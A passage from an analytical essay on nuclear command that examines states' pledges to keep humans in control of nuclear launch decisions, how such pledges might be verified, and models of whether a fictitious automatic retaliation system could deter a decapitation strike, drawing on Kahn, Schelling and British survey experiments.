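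Hines, who had worked among these analysts in the 1980s, traces their errors to several habits. Some assumed that Soviet leaders all agreed, and dismissed contrary statements as propaganda. Some quoted remarks from the 1950s and 1960s as if they described current policy, a habit that continues in articles that use Soviet proposals to explain Perimeter as it is in 2026. Others projected their own arguments onto the enemy, so those who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war tended to conclude that the Soviet Union was already doing so.

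Translation made this worse. Some American linguists translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", which made Soviet writing sound more eager for battle than it was. Soviet translators used *ustrashenie*, which suggests intimidation, for American "deterrence", but *sderzhivanie*, or restraint, for Soviet deterrence.

Officials have a different problem, which is that their subordinates try to please them. Hines recalls that analysts in the early Reagan years adapted their judgments, usually without realising it, to what they thought their superiors expected. The most senior officials of earlier years had often done better than their analysts, mainly because they looked at the data themselves and ignored the interpretation that came with it. Officials still make poor forecasts. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, note that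 five years ago the Pentagon predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which has so far not happened.

The less alarming explanation is not always right. Hines also found Americans who had underrated Soviet ambitions by assuming that Moscow was content with equality. Burr and Savranskaya report that American officials came to play down the chance of Soviet pre-emption when Soviet leaders had not ruled it out. A sceptic who has spent years correcting stories about doomsday machines may be slow to accept the first good evidence of an automatic mode. Hines himself admits that, in arguing that the Soviet army did not treat nuclear weapons casually, he overstated its readiness to attack with conventional ones. He then heard others use his argument to portray Soviet generals as reckless.

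The analysts' dislike of uncertainty disturbed him most. The two extreme camps attacked each other, but were harsher on anyone who called the evidence ambiguous. An analyst today who thinks there is a 67 per cent chance that an automatic mode exists and a 6 per cent chance that it is used in peacetime can expect a similar reception, because neither estimate fits a simple account.

Journalists have strong reasons to prefer the simple story. A team that has spent months collecting two million documents needs a finding that justifies the effort, and news that Russia has rebuilt its barracks hardly does. Kristensen's remark that it was "absolutely incredible" that reporters had found such material makes a better headline than his view that Russia was mainly modernising old Soviet systems and that this did not significantly change the balance between the major powers.

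## Promises of human control and whether they can be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made or endorsed the opposite claim, promising that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Only Israel and North Korea are missing from the list in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The wording of these promises varies considerably. A state that had an automatic retaliation mode but kept it off could truthfully make any of them, and it could make some even with the mode on.

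### What governments have promised

The fullest promise came in July 2022 from three of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a paper for an NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" includes judging warnings, and "executing" includes sending orders. The paper doesn't mention AI, so the promise applies equally to a simple circuit. The promise is weak because each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

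A month earlier Britain had promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. The promise concerns who is in charge rather than who performs each step. It is hard to apply after a decapitation strike, when a British submarine commander would open a sealed letter from a prime minister who might be dead.

The American wording has changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions, but dropped the reference to critical actions. Read literally, the older text requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. The Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation,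 which it probably is. Congress has a narrower policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not how warnings are judged or orders transmitted. In a white paper a year later, China said that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that the relevant weapons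 must be under human control. Responsibility is weaker than control, since a government can hold a general responsible for something a machine did.

Russia took longer to make a similar statement. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. Its national report for the 2026 NPT conference went further. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes Russia as ensuring "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" and reports no known earlier Russian statement like it. Russia also states in the report that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

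The meaning also depends on the translation. *Messages from Moscow* translates the phrase as "strict control" by the country's leaders, while the Arms Control Association's machine translation has "strict oversight". The Russian word is presumably *kontrol'*, which usually means checking or supervising something rather than operating it. Russia has not said that a person must act after an attack has begun, or that the automatic option General Khalin described will stay switched off.

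India said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The demand for human control covers a simple automatic trigger, but the published policies would cover one only if it contained AI. The Assembly cannot enforce either measure. Mexico, which proposed the text, assured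 delegates that the resolution would create no new mechanism or process, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not among the listed opponents, must have abstained.

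Three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had already promised much of what the Assembly was asking for. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), they objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeated their 2022 pledge. Japan abstained for a similar reason. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes a harsher American complaint about a "global governance regime", but that complaint was about a separate, broader resolution on military AI. Russia's vote is at least consistent with its dislike of undefined terms.

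Some supporters were also dissatisfied. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records Switzerland's regret that the text ignored what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which had not supported it anyway.

At the NPT conference in the spring of 2026, many states supported a draft calling for human control of nuclear weapons at all times, and several wanted it to mention decisions on use explicitly (Arms Control Association, *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, 2026). Sethi and Samudra (2026) call the early support unusually broad. But on 21 May the conference president circulated a new draft without the call for human control. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found in it only a general reference to discussing the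 risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. If so, Russia resisted a shared text only weeks after volunteering a promise of its own. These positions are compatible because a government that writes its own promise also gets to interpret it. The conference ended without any agreement, and Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites a sentence about Iran as a major reason.

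### Could a state with an automatic mode sign?

In the launch rule set out earlier, A stands for the leader's advance authority and H for an officer's choice to launch, both of which are human acts. Automatic retaliation removes H but keeps A, so a government could argue that a person still made the decision when the leader switched the system on. That argument has some merit, since someone who sets a trap has decided to catch whatever walks into it. But the leader would have decided before knowing whether there would be an attack, who would carry it out, or whether the detectors would be right. Most people who hear that humans will control "the decision to use nuclear weapons" surely expect somebody to make it based on the facts at the time.

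The table assumes a simple trigger without AI, which a leader has switched on in a crisis.

| Pledge | Covers the judging of warnings? | Applies only to AI? | Could the state make it truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Yes | No | Hardly, because no person would check the detectors or send the order |
| UK, June 2022 | Not explicitly | No | Arguably, while a political leader could still switch the system off |
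| US Congress, fiscal year 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| US and China, 2024 | No | Not in its wording | Yes, if switching the system on counts as the decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | No | Yes, on the same reading |
| General Assembly, main demand | Yes, in general terms | No | Doubtful, since nobody defined "control" |

A government could make a stricter pledge that no command post or missile will send a launch order unless a person, after learning of the attack, chooses to send it. This would rule out an automatic mode, whether or not it used AI, but would still allow predelegation and command missiles that relay an officer's order. No nuclear-armed state has explicitly promised this, though the 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States comes close.

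### What each false claim would gain

A false promise of human control is useful with almost everyone except the main audience for a false claim of automation, an enemy who might try to kill the leaders. It can reassure allies and voters, deflect demands for new rules, and make a rival's system look reckless by comparison. It may also persuade the rival that it doesn't need an automatic system of its own. But an attacker who believes the promise may conclude that killing the right people would prevent retaliation.

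A state can try to get both benefits by telling different audiences different things. In 2026 Russian diplomats promised decisive human involvement, while the government's newspaper reported that AI decides whether to launch Perimeter's command missiles. At least one of these statements is misleading. Khalin's claim doesn't contradict the diplomats in the same way, because it was only about what the equipment could do.

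False claims of automation and false promises of human control both depend on a step that leaves little trace, but the false promises are harder to expose. A state that claims automation could, in principle, show its system launching a missile with nobody at the controls, whereas a state that promises human control has to prove that it has no way to launch without a human. It can show visitors an officer with a working key and still have a second circuit, unknown even to the officer, that doesn't need the key.

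### Ways of checking

Before anyone can check a promise of human control, states have to agree on what human control requires. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states broadly agree that human control is needed but have not defined which actions must remain under it.

Most current proposals call for more openness rather than inspection. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) urges nuclear states to disclose more about their "fail-safe" measures, meant to keep their weapons safe, secure and reliable. Britain, for instance, could tell Parliament more and raise the subject with the other four NPT nuclear powers. *The need for an international law-informed code of conduct* proposes a non-binding code for nuclear command systems, modelled on an existing one for ballistic missiles, because a treaty seems unlikely.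 The Arms Control Association wants the five powers to negotiate a binding declaration. Breaking a promise would then violate an agreement, but would be no easier to detect.

The easiest check would be for governments to publish their procedures. A government could state how many people must act, whether that changes if the leaders are dead, and whether any equipment can send an order by itself. It could lie, but some of its own officers would recognise such a specific lie. Publishing too much detail would be risky, because an enemy who learned that retaliation needs two officers at one of three posts would know whom to kill. A government could avoid this by publishing the rule without the numbers or places.

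Exchanges between militaries allow follow-up questions, so a foreign officer could ask what would happen if everyone in the reserve command post were dead. The reassuring answer is "nothing", but that answer would also most interest someone planning a decapitation strike. Every method of checking has this problem, because proof that a launch needs people also proves that an enemy can prevent it by killing them. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023), in *Truth or Dare*, observe that nearly all states use both openness and deliberate ambiguity to deter attack. Russia's 2026 report warns more bluntly that ill-considered transparency could increase the danger.

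In a demonstration, visitors could watch a crew receive simulated readings of a nuclear attack and decline to act, then see whether the equipment sent an order anyway. If it didn't, they would know that an officer's refusal could block an order with the equipment set up as it was that day. They would also learn what readings the detectors respond to and how long the crew has to decide, which could help an enemy fake an attack or disable the detectors. The hosts could protect these secrets by using a mock-up, but then the visitors would learn only how the mock-up worked.

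Inspections could provide useful evidence of human control even if they covered only the parts that aren't secret. Suppose the only power cable to a transmitter ran through a switch that a person had to hold closed. Inspectors could trace the cable and look at the switch without seeing any codes, software or target lists. This would be far better evidence than a speech promising human control, since no program can close a switch that has no motor. But inspectors would need to see every transmitter, including those on command missiles. If a state had ten transmitters and had hidden a bypass at one, inspectors who chose three at random would have only a 30 per cent chance of visiting the one with the bypass. The switch would also be an obvious target for a saboteur, and generals who fear losing their command links would strongly dislike it.

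### Are unverifiable promises worth having?

A promise of human control is very weak evidence about a country's equipment. Suppose an outsider sees a 40 per cent chance that a state has an automatic mode, and thinks that states without one would promise human control 95 per cent of the time and states with one 80 per cent of the time. The promise should then lower the outsider's estimate only from 40 to 36 per cent.

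With the same numbers, a refusal would raise the estimate to 73 per cent. But states often refuse for other reasons, as the vote on the UN resolution shows. If 50 per cent of states without an automatic mode would vote against such a text anyway, and 60 per cent of states with one would do so, a "no" raises the estimate only to 44 per cent.

The better argument for promises is that they affect the governments that make them. An official who opposes an automatic mode can cite the government's own words, and a contractor who proposes one has to explain why those words don't rule it out. Congress has made a version of the American pledge a statement of policy, and its committees can ask generals about it. A promise also gives a potential whistleblower a definite statement to compare with the facts. Most leaders probably want humans to keep making the decision to use nuclear weapons anyway, so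 a promise may help rivals who already agree on this to stop suspecting each other.

The case against these promises is that they can make a problem look solved. Someone who reads that the American and Chinese presidents have agreed on human control may not notice that their statement leaves out warning systems, where a machine's mistake could persuade a human to launch. Promises that mention only AI have a similar gap, since an automatic trigger can work without AI. Governments can also offer a promise in place of a firmer commitment, as France, Britain and the United States arguably did when they restated theirs while voting against the resolution.

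In their 2022 paper, the same three governments also state, three items above the pledge of human control, that they do not target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory. Outsiders can't check this either, and crews could presumably retarget the weapons quickly in a crisis. The statement still has some value, because a missile launched by accident may fall into the sea, but it doesn't mean that the three countries have no targets. Similarly, a promise of human control probably describes an ordinary day accurately, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen in a war.

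## Can a fictitious automatic system deter?

A fictitious automatic system can deter an attack if the potential attacker believes it exists, and sometimes a very slight belief is enough. Creating even that much belief is hard, because a government can announce that its missiles will launch by themselves just as easily when this is false as when it is true. The fiction is useful only to a state whose ordinary ability to retaliate is in serious doubt.

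The argument for it has four steps:

1. After a decapitation strike, retaliation is doubtful, because the people who could order it may be dead, cut off or unwilling.
2. A machine that launches when its conditions are met removes that doubt.
3. An attacker acts on what it believes about the machine, whatever is really in the bunker.
4. A fictitious machine that the attacker believes in therefore deters as well as a real one, and it can never launch by mistake.

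In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from the American nuclear strategist's books, Wohlstetter (2010) reports that Kahn discussed a choice between two nuclear forces. One is invulnerable but carries a 1 per cent risk of accidental war. The other is safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most people preferred the second. A fictitious automatic system is appealing because, if the enemy believed in it, it would seem to offer the advantages of both forces.

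### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn described the extreme form of automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, and an American air force magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined that the United States could spend $10 billion to build a device able to destroy all human life. Engineers would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set it off. Kahn wrote that, apart from the risk of coding errors, this would seem the ideal way to deter a direct attack, since attacking would automatically kill the Soviet leader and population.

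Kahn then rejected the machine, because a failure of deterrence "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting people in charge of it would not make it acceptable, since hardly any government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world. He had once been wary of discussing the machine in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for one, but he found that almost everybody thought it unacceptable.

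Kahn also imagined a less extreme device, the Homicide Pact Machine, which would automatically destroy both sides if deterrence failed. A fully automatic Perimeter would come close to this, because it would fire ordinary missiles at the enemy rather than destroy the Earth. Kahn thought a homicide pact had many of the same drawbacks, in milder form.

According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A fictitious system does well on several of these criteria.

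| Kahn's test | Real automatic retaliation | Fictitious automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Frightening** | Yes, if the enemy knows about it | Only if the enemy believes in it |
| **Inexorable** | Yes, while it works and stays on | No, because officers still choose |
| **Persuasive** | Hard to prove | Impossible to prove honestly |
| **Cheap** | Fairly, if the sensors and radio links already exist | Very |
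| **Not prone to accidents** | No | Yes, as far as the machine is concerned |
| **Controllable** | Only until the conditions are met | Yes |

A real system buys certainty at the price of control. A fictitious one keeps control, but everything then depends on persuasion.

### Would survivors really fail to retaliate?

Kahn gave a good reason to doubt that a president would retaliate. He wrote that a president who calmed down enough to think would see that nothing could undo the damage. Revenge might then seem less sensible than making the best of a bad situation.

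But an attacker can't rely on this. Kahn also wrote that the mere existence of a country's nuclear weapons must give an enemy qualms, because that country might use them "accidentally, irresponsibly, or in desperation". He thought a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage. If he was right, the threat of ordinary retaliation can deter even when the retaliation is quite doubtful.

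Thomas Schelling based his theory of the "threat that leaves something to chance" on this doubt. A government that can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still credibly raise the risk of one. Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, since both would die. But if one moves towards the edge, an accident becomes more likely, and the other may give in.

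Schelling also observed that a responsible government finds it as hard to guarantee its own moderation as to appear irrational when that would be useful. The guarantee would be weakest after a decapitation strike, when the attacker would be relying on the restraint of officers it may know nothing about, who had just lost their commanders and perhaps their families.

If two climbers are roped together, one can threaten the other by stepping towards the edge of a cliff, which endangers them both. A state that bluffs about having an automatic system is trying to make the same kind of threat without the danger. Its threat is harder to make convincing, because the second climber can see the edge and feel the rope, whereas an attacker has to take the state's word that the machine exists.

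### What a machine would settle

Schelling thought a state could sensibly bind itself to carry out a terrible threat if the adversary understood the arrangement and could control its own behaviour, because the threat would then never need to be carried out. Automatic retaliation is the most literal way to do this. The political scientist Dan Reiter, quoted in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), points out that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

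Leaders who dislike giving up control may never switch on an automatic system, and an attacker knows this. Even if they do switch it on, it is useless unless some missiles survive the attack.

An attacker may also try to stay just below a machine's fixed trigger. Kahn's machine responds to five nuclear explosions, so an attacker who knew the number could use four, or kill the leaders with conventional weapons. A fictitious machine has no such number for a spy to find, and a government could keep the supposed trigger vague, but vagueness makes the claim less convincing. Schelling warned that if a commitment is ambiguous, an opponent will expect the country that made it to look for a way out.

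### Belief is not free

Schelling tells a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* that supports the third step of the argument. A chemist who makes bombs for anarchists walks safely past the London police because he carries a flask of explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. He explains that the explosives alone would not protect him: "What is effective is the belief those people have in my will". By the same logic, a flask of water would have protected him too if the police had believed it held explosives.

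But the police had grounds for their belief, since they knew he supplied the anarchists. Outsiders have no comparable reason to think a particular command post works without officers. A real automatic system would probably leave traces over the years, such as technicians who installed it or tests that somebody noticed. A government with a fictitious system would have to invent these traces or hope that nobody looked for them.

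The government would also have to keep the system's non-existence secret for as long as it wanted protection. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a defector or an intercepted message exposed the bluff, the chance of exposure within twenty years would be 64 per cent. The government might not find out, and could go on relying on a bluff that its enemy had seen through.

Officials in an adversary's government may disagree about whether a claimed automatic system exists. The intelligence service might take the claim seriously while the generals dismiss it. A leader who wanted to attack could then choose to believe the advisers who called it a bluff.

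### How much belief is enough?

A simple model shows why a slight belief can sometimes prevent an attack. Suppose that an attacker gains 1 if there is no retaliation and loses 20 if there is. If r is its estimate of the chance of retaliation, it attacks when:

(1 − r) × 1 > r × 20

This means that it attacks when r is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Now let:

- h = the chance of retaliation if people have to decide
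- m = the chance of retaliation if an automatic system is switched on
- b = the attacker's belief that such a system exists and is on

The attacker's overall estimate is then:

r = (1 − b) × h + b × m

If h is 3 per cent and m is 90 per cent, the attacker would go ahead without the claim. But if the attacker sees just over a 2 per cent chance that the machine exists, r rises above 4.8 per cent and the attacker holds back. If h is already 30 per cent, the claim makes no difference because the attacker would hold back without it.

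| Chance of retaliation by people | Belief in the machine needed to prevent the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 2.0% |
| 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 30% | None |

The favourable result depends on an unusual pair of numbers: a 90 per cent chance that a machine would succeed in retaliating and a 3 per cent chance that people would. If the machine would succeed that often, the missiles and radio links must survive at least 90 per cent of the time. People's chance could then be as low as 3 per cent only if those with authority almost never survived, or if the survivors would retaliate only about one time in thirty. This might be true of a small nuclear state in which one leader holds all the authority and has delegated none, but not of a country with missile submarines at sea and reserve commanders who can order them to fire.

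If h is low because the attack would destroy most of the missiles, the machine would also have little to fire. With m at 10 per cent, deterring the attacker would require a belief of about 25 per cent. The required belief also depends on how much the attacker expects to lose from retaliation. An attacker that expected to lose only 5 would attack whenever r was below 16.7 per cent, so with m back at 90 per cent, deterring it would require a belief of nearly 16 per cent. An attacker that expected to lose 100 would already be deterred by the 3 per cent chance that people would retaliate.

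The claim can also backfire, because it may suggest that a government doesn't trust its own officers. Suppose an attacker puts h at 6 per cent, which is enough to deter it. It then hears the claim, gives the machine a 1 per cent chance of being real, and concludes that a government confident in its officers wouldn't need to make it up. If the attacker lowers h to 3 per cent as a result, r falls to 3.9 per cent and it goes ahead with the attack.

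A fictitious automatic system might also deter an enemy who doesn't believe in it. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategist who analysed nuclear threats at the RAND Corporation, listed four ways to make a threat plausible in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Leaders who falsely claim to have a doomsday machine are pretending to do the first, but they may also seem reckless. The enemy might then expect them to retaliate in person.

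### Cheap talk

Economists and political scientists use "cheap talk" for statements that require no sacrifice and that a speaker could make just as easily if they were false. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling described bargaining as a process in which each side interprets the other's behaviour, knowing that the other is doing the same. An attacker who hears that a rival's missiles are automatic will therefore ask why the rival would want it to believe that.

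Suppose the attacker in the example initially sees a 1 per cent chance that the machine exists. Deterring it requires raising that estimate to a little over 2 per cent, so the claim would have to be about twice as likely to come from a state that has the machine as from one that doesn't. If states with the machine would make the claim 90 per cent of the time and states without it 30 per cent of the time, the attacker's estimate rises to 2.9 per cent and the bluff works.

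But if the bluff works, every vulnerable state has a reason to try it. Once the attacker expects states without a machine to make the claim as often as states with one, 90 per cent of the time, hearing it changes nothing. The attacker still puts the chance that the machine exists at 1 per cent, and attacks. A claim that any state can make can therefore work on an attacker who hasn't thought about bluffing, or who believes that the government is unusually honest, but it has little effect on one who expects bluffing.

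A claim that any state could easily make has one remaining use, which is to stop an enemy from concluding that the state has no automatic system. If states with such systems always announced them, silence would reveal that a state had none. A state whose enemy initially saw a 3 per cent chance that it had a system would then have to claim one just to keep that estimate from falling. The claim would prevent an attack without raising the enemy's estimate.

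Silence is that revealing only if governments with automatic systems would announce them. *Dr. Strangelove* gives a reason to expect that they would. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, and nobody can switch it off. The Soviet leader plans to announce it the following Monday, but an American general launches an attack first. Dr. Strangelove complains that the whole point of such a machine is lost if its owner keeps it a secret.

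States don't always tell their adversaries about the deterrents they build. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, although one Soviet official did want to notify the adversary of a proposed automatic version. In 2009, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a journalist told the former CIA director James Woolsey that the Soviet Union had built a doomsday device. "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," he replied. If Woolsey was being candid, even a former head of the CIA didn't know about the supposed deterrent. A fictitious system at least avoids this problem, because a state that made one up to deter an enemy would have no reason to hide the claim.

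### Costly signals

James Fearon, the political scientist who analysed why states misrepresent their strength, distinguishes two kinds of signal that are more persuasive than cheap talk. A state can sink costs, which means spending something it will never get back, or it can tie its hands by making the consequences of backing down worse. Slantchev explains that a state bears sunk costs whatever happens, but faces those consequences only if it fails to carry out its threat. He argues that military moves do both at once. Mobilising an army is expensive and also makes retreat less attractive.

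In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because those who don't intend to fight won't accept the cost. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Real leaders sometimes seem to bluff, and Fearon treated this mismatch with his model as a puzzle.

A claim of automatic retaliation is hard to back with costly signals. Spending money on a bunker, detectors and command missiles shows that a government is serious about retaliating. But a system that relies on officers needs nearly all the same equipment, so a bluffer would spend about as much as an honest government. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which all four kinds of cost, including installment costs and reducible costs, could improve credibility when they were high. This doesn't help much here, because an honest government needs a cost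 that a liar would be less willing to pay.

Tying hands usually works through reputation, because a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak. But a leader who threatens automatic retaliation after their own death won't be alive to suffer that loss of reputation if the threat proves empty. Even a solemn public promise therefore adds little credibility to a threat to retaliate for a decapitation strike.

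A bluff is easier to expose if a government says the machine will respond to a lesser provocation, such as another country sending aircraft into a war zone. If the aircraft arrive and nothing happens, the leader is still alive and everyone knows that the claim was false or the machine didn't work. This risk of exposure makes bluffing more dangerous and the claim somewhat more believable.

Publicly removing the duty officers from every post able to order retaliation would be a better signal, if an adversary could verify it. A government with a real automatic system would lose little by doing this, but a bluffing government would lose its ability to retaliate. It would also lose the human control that made bluffing attractive.

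The commitments that Schelling admired were visible. American troops in West Berlin could not have defeated the Soviet army, but if they had died there, the United States could not have stayed out of the war. He wrote that words rarely create such a commitment, and said of threats to blow up the world, "Just saying so won't do it." Still, he conceded that displays of impulsiveness and automatic reaction were "not entirely without substance".

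Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, are more optimistic that a bluff could work. They acknowledge that states would have an incentive to bluff and would almost certainly refuse to reveal their source code. But they argue that recent progress in AI makes automatic launch technically plausible, and that an enemy might believe an autocrat who distrusts his generals or is losing a war would take the risk. They also suggest that a government could stage a demonstration or send private messages to the target. In their view, the target only needs to see a reasonable chance that the system exists.

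That fits the model above, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". *Delegating Destruction* requires only a belief greater than zero for its argument. A belief of one in a thousand would meet that requirement, but it would not deter any attacker in the table who was not already deterred.

### The experiments with members of parliament and the public

The best evidence on how people react to automated nuclear threats comes from three survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

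Some respondents read that the threat was under human control, while others read that Russian AI would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should cross the line, which measured the threat's effectiveness, and estimated the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake.

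The first two studies used an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In the first, one version of the text said that Putin would make the final decision, and the other said that a computer would make it instead. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording might exaggerate the contrast, since a real system could include an override, so they left it out of the second and third studies. The third study used a sample of members of parliament that roughly matched the party make-up of the House of Commons. Because this sample was so small, each member read both versions, in random order.

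| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondents** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely?** | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Did it make people less willing to cross the line?** | Yes | Not to a statistically significant degree | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
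| **Did it raise the perceived risk of an accident?** | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly increase how threatening Russia seemed, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat pushed answers close to the limits of the scale.

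The researchers also tested a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 35 per cent of the public thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after an explicit threat. Among members of parliament, the automated threat reduced support by 13.3 percentage points compared with the vague warning, but by only about 9 points compared with the human-controlled threat. A government may therefore get part of the effect by making an explicit nuclear threat, without pretending to have an automated system.

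The public found automated threats more credible in both studies, but the members of parliament, who are closer to power, did not. The members were less willing to cross the line, but the 9 per cent figure represents only about ten of the 117 people.

Oddly, the members backed down more even though they didn't think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The members may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but they have different implications for a bluff. If politicians mainly want an excuse, a fiction that the public believes could work even on leaders who privately doubt it.

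### What the experiments leave out

Respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, so the experiments did not test whether anyone would believe a false claim, which is the hardest part of the bluff. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, an audience that thought there was a one-in-four chance that the system was real would raise its estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 3 percentage points, instead of the 12.3 in the first study.

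Even the confirmation didn't persuade everybody. A working machine that was switched on and would launch when it detected NATO aircraft should have made nuclear use very likely, yet members of parliament put the chance at 39 per cent, up from 38.5 per cent. If they thought a real machine would launch 90 per cent of the time, that rise implies they gave the machine about a 1 per cent chance of being real. They may instead have expected somebody to override it, or not have read the scenario so literally.

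The scenario also differs from a decapitation strike, the case in which a fictitious system should be most useful. Ordinary retaliation is most doubtful after such a strike, so automation might add more there. In the scenario, Russia was using the threat to protect a conquest, and NATO was considering a conventional defence of an ally, not an attack on the Russian leadership. The British respondents also weighed the stakes very differently from the attacker in the model. Someone who sees a 39 per cent chance of nuclear use and still wants to cross the line must think the loss would be at most about 1.6 times the gain, compared with 20 times in the model. Many respondents may have felt that strongly about defending a NATO member, or not considered the consequences as they would in a real war.

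The two versions differed in more than whether a person or a machine would decide. The automated one mentioned AI, which people know from alarming films, and described how the machine would detect NATO's forces. A simple electronic trigger might have produced a weaker reaction. The experiment also can't separate fear of a deliberate launch from fear of a malfunction. The public thought automation made an accident more likely, which could have made some people more cautious even if they found the threat no more believable.

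Public opinion matters to some extent, because politicians take account of it. *Atomic Responsiveness*, another survey experiment that included British members of parliament, found that public opinion can both enable and constrain their preferences on using nuclear weapons. But a handful of people would probably decide in secret whether to launch a decapitation strike. They would have intelligence reports about the supposed machine, and analysts whose job was to assess whether it was a bluff.

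## Does claiming automation make a crisis more dangerous?

An adversary who believes that a rival's missiles would launch by themselves may hold back from attacking, or may decide that such a system is too dangerous to leave alone. It could then strike early, prepare to disable the rival's command system, or build an automatic system of its own. The claim can also harm the government that makes it. Its leaders may feel obliged to build what they have described, its officers may plan around a system that doesn't exist, and others may doubt its true warnings if they discover the bluff. An early strike would be the worst of these outcomes, but it depends on an unusual combination of beliefs.

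### Striking before the machine misfires

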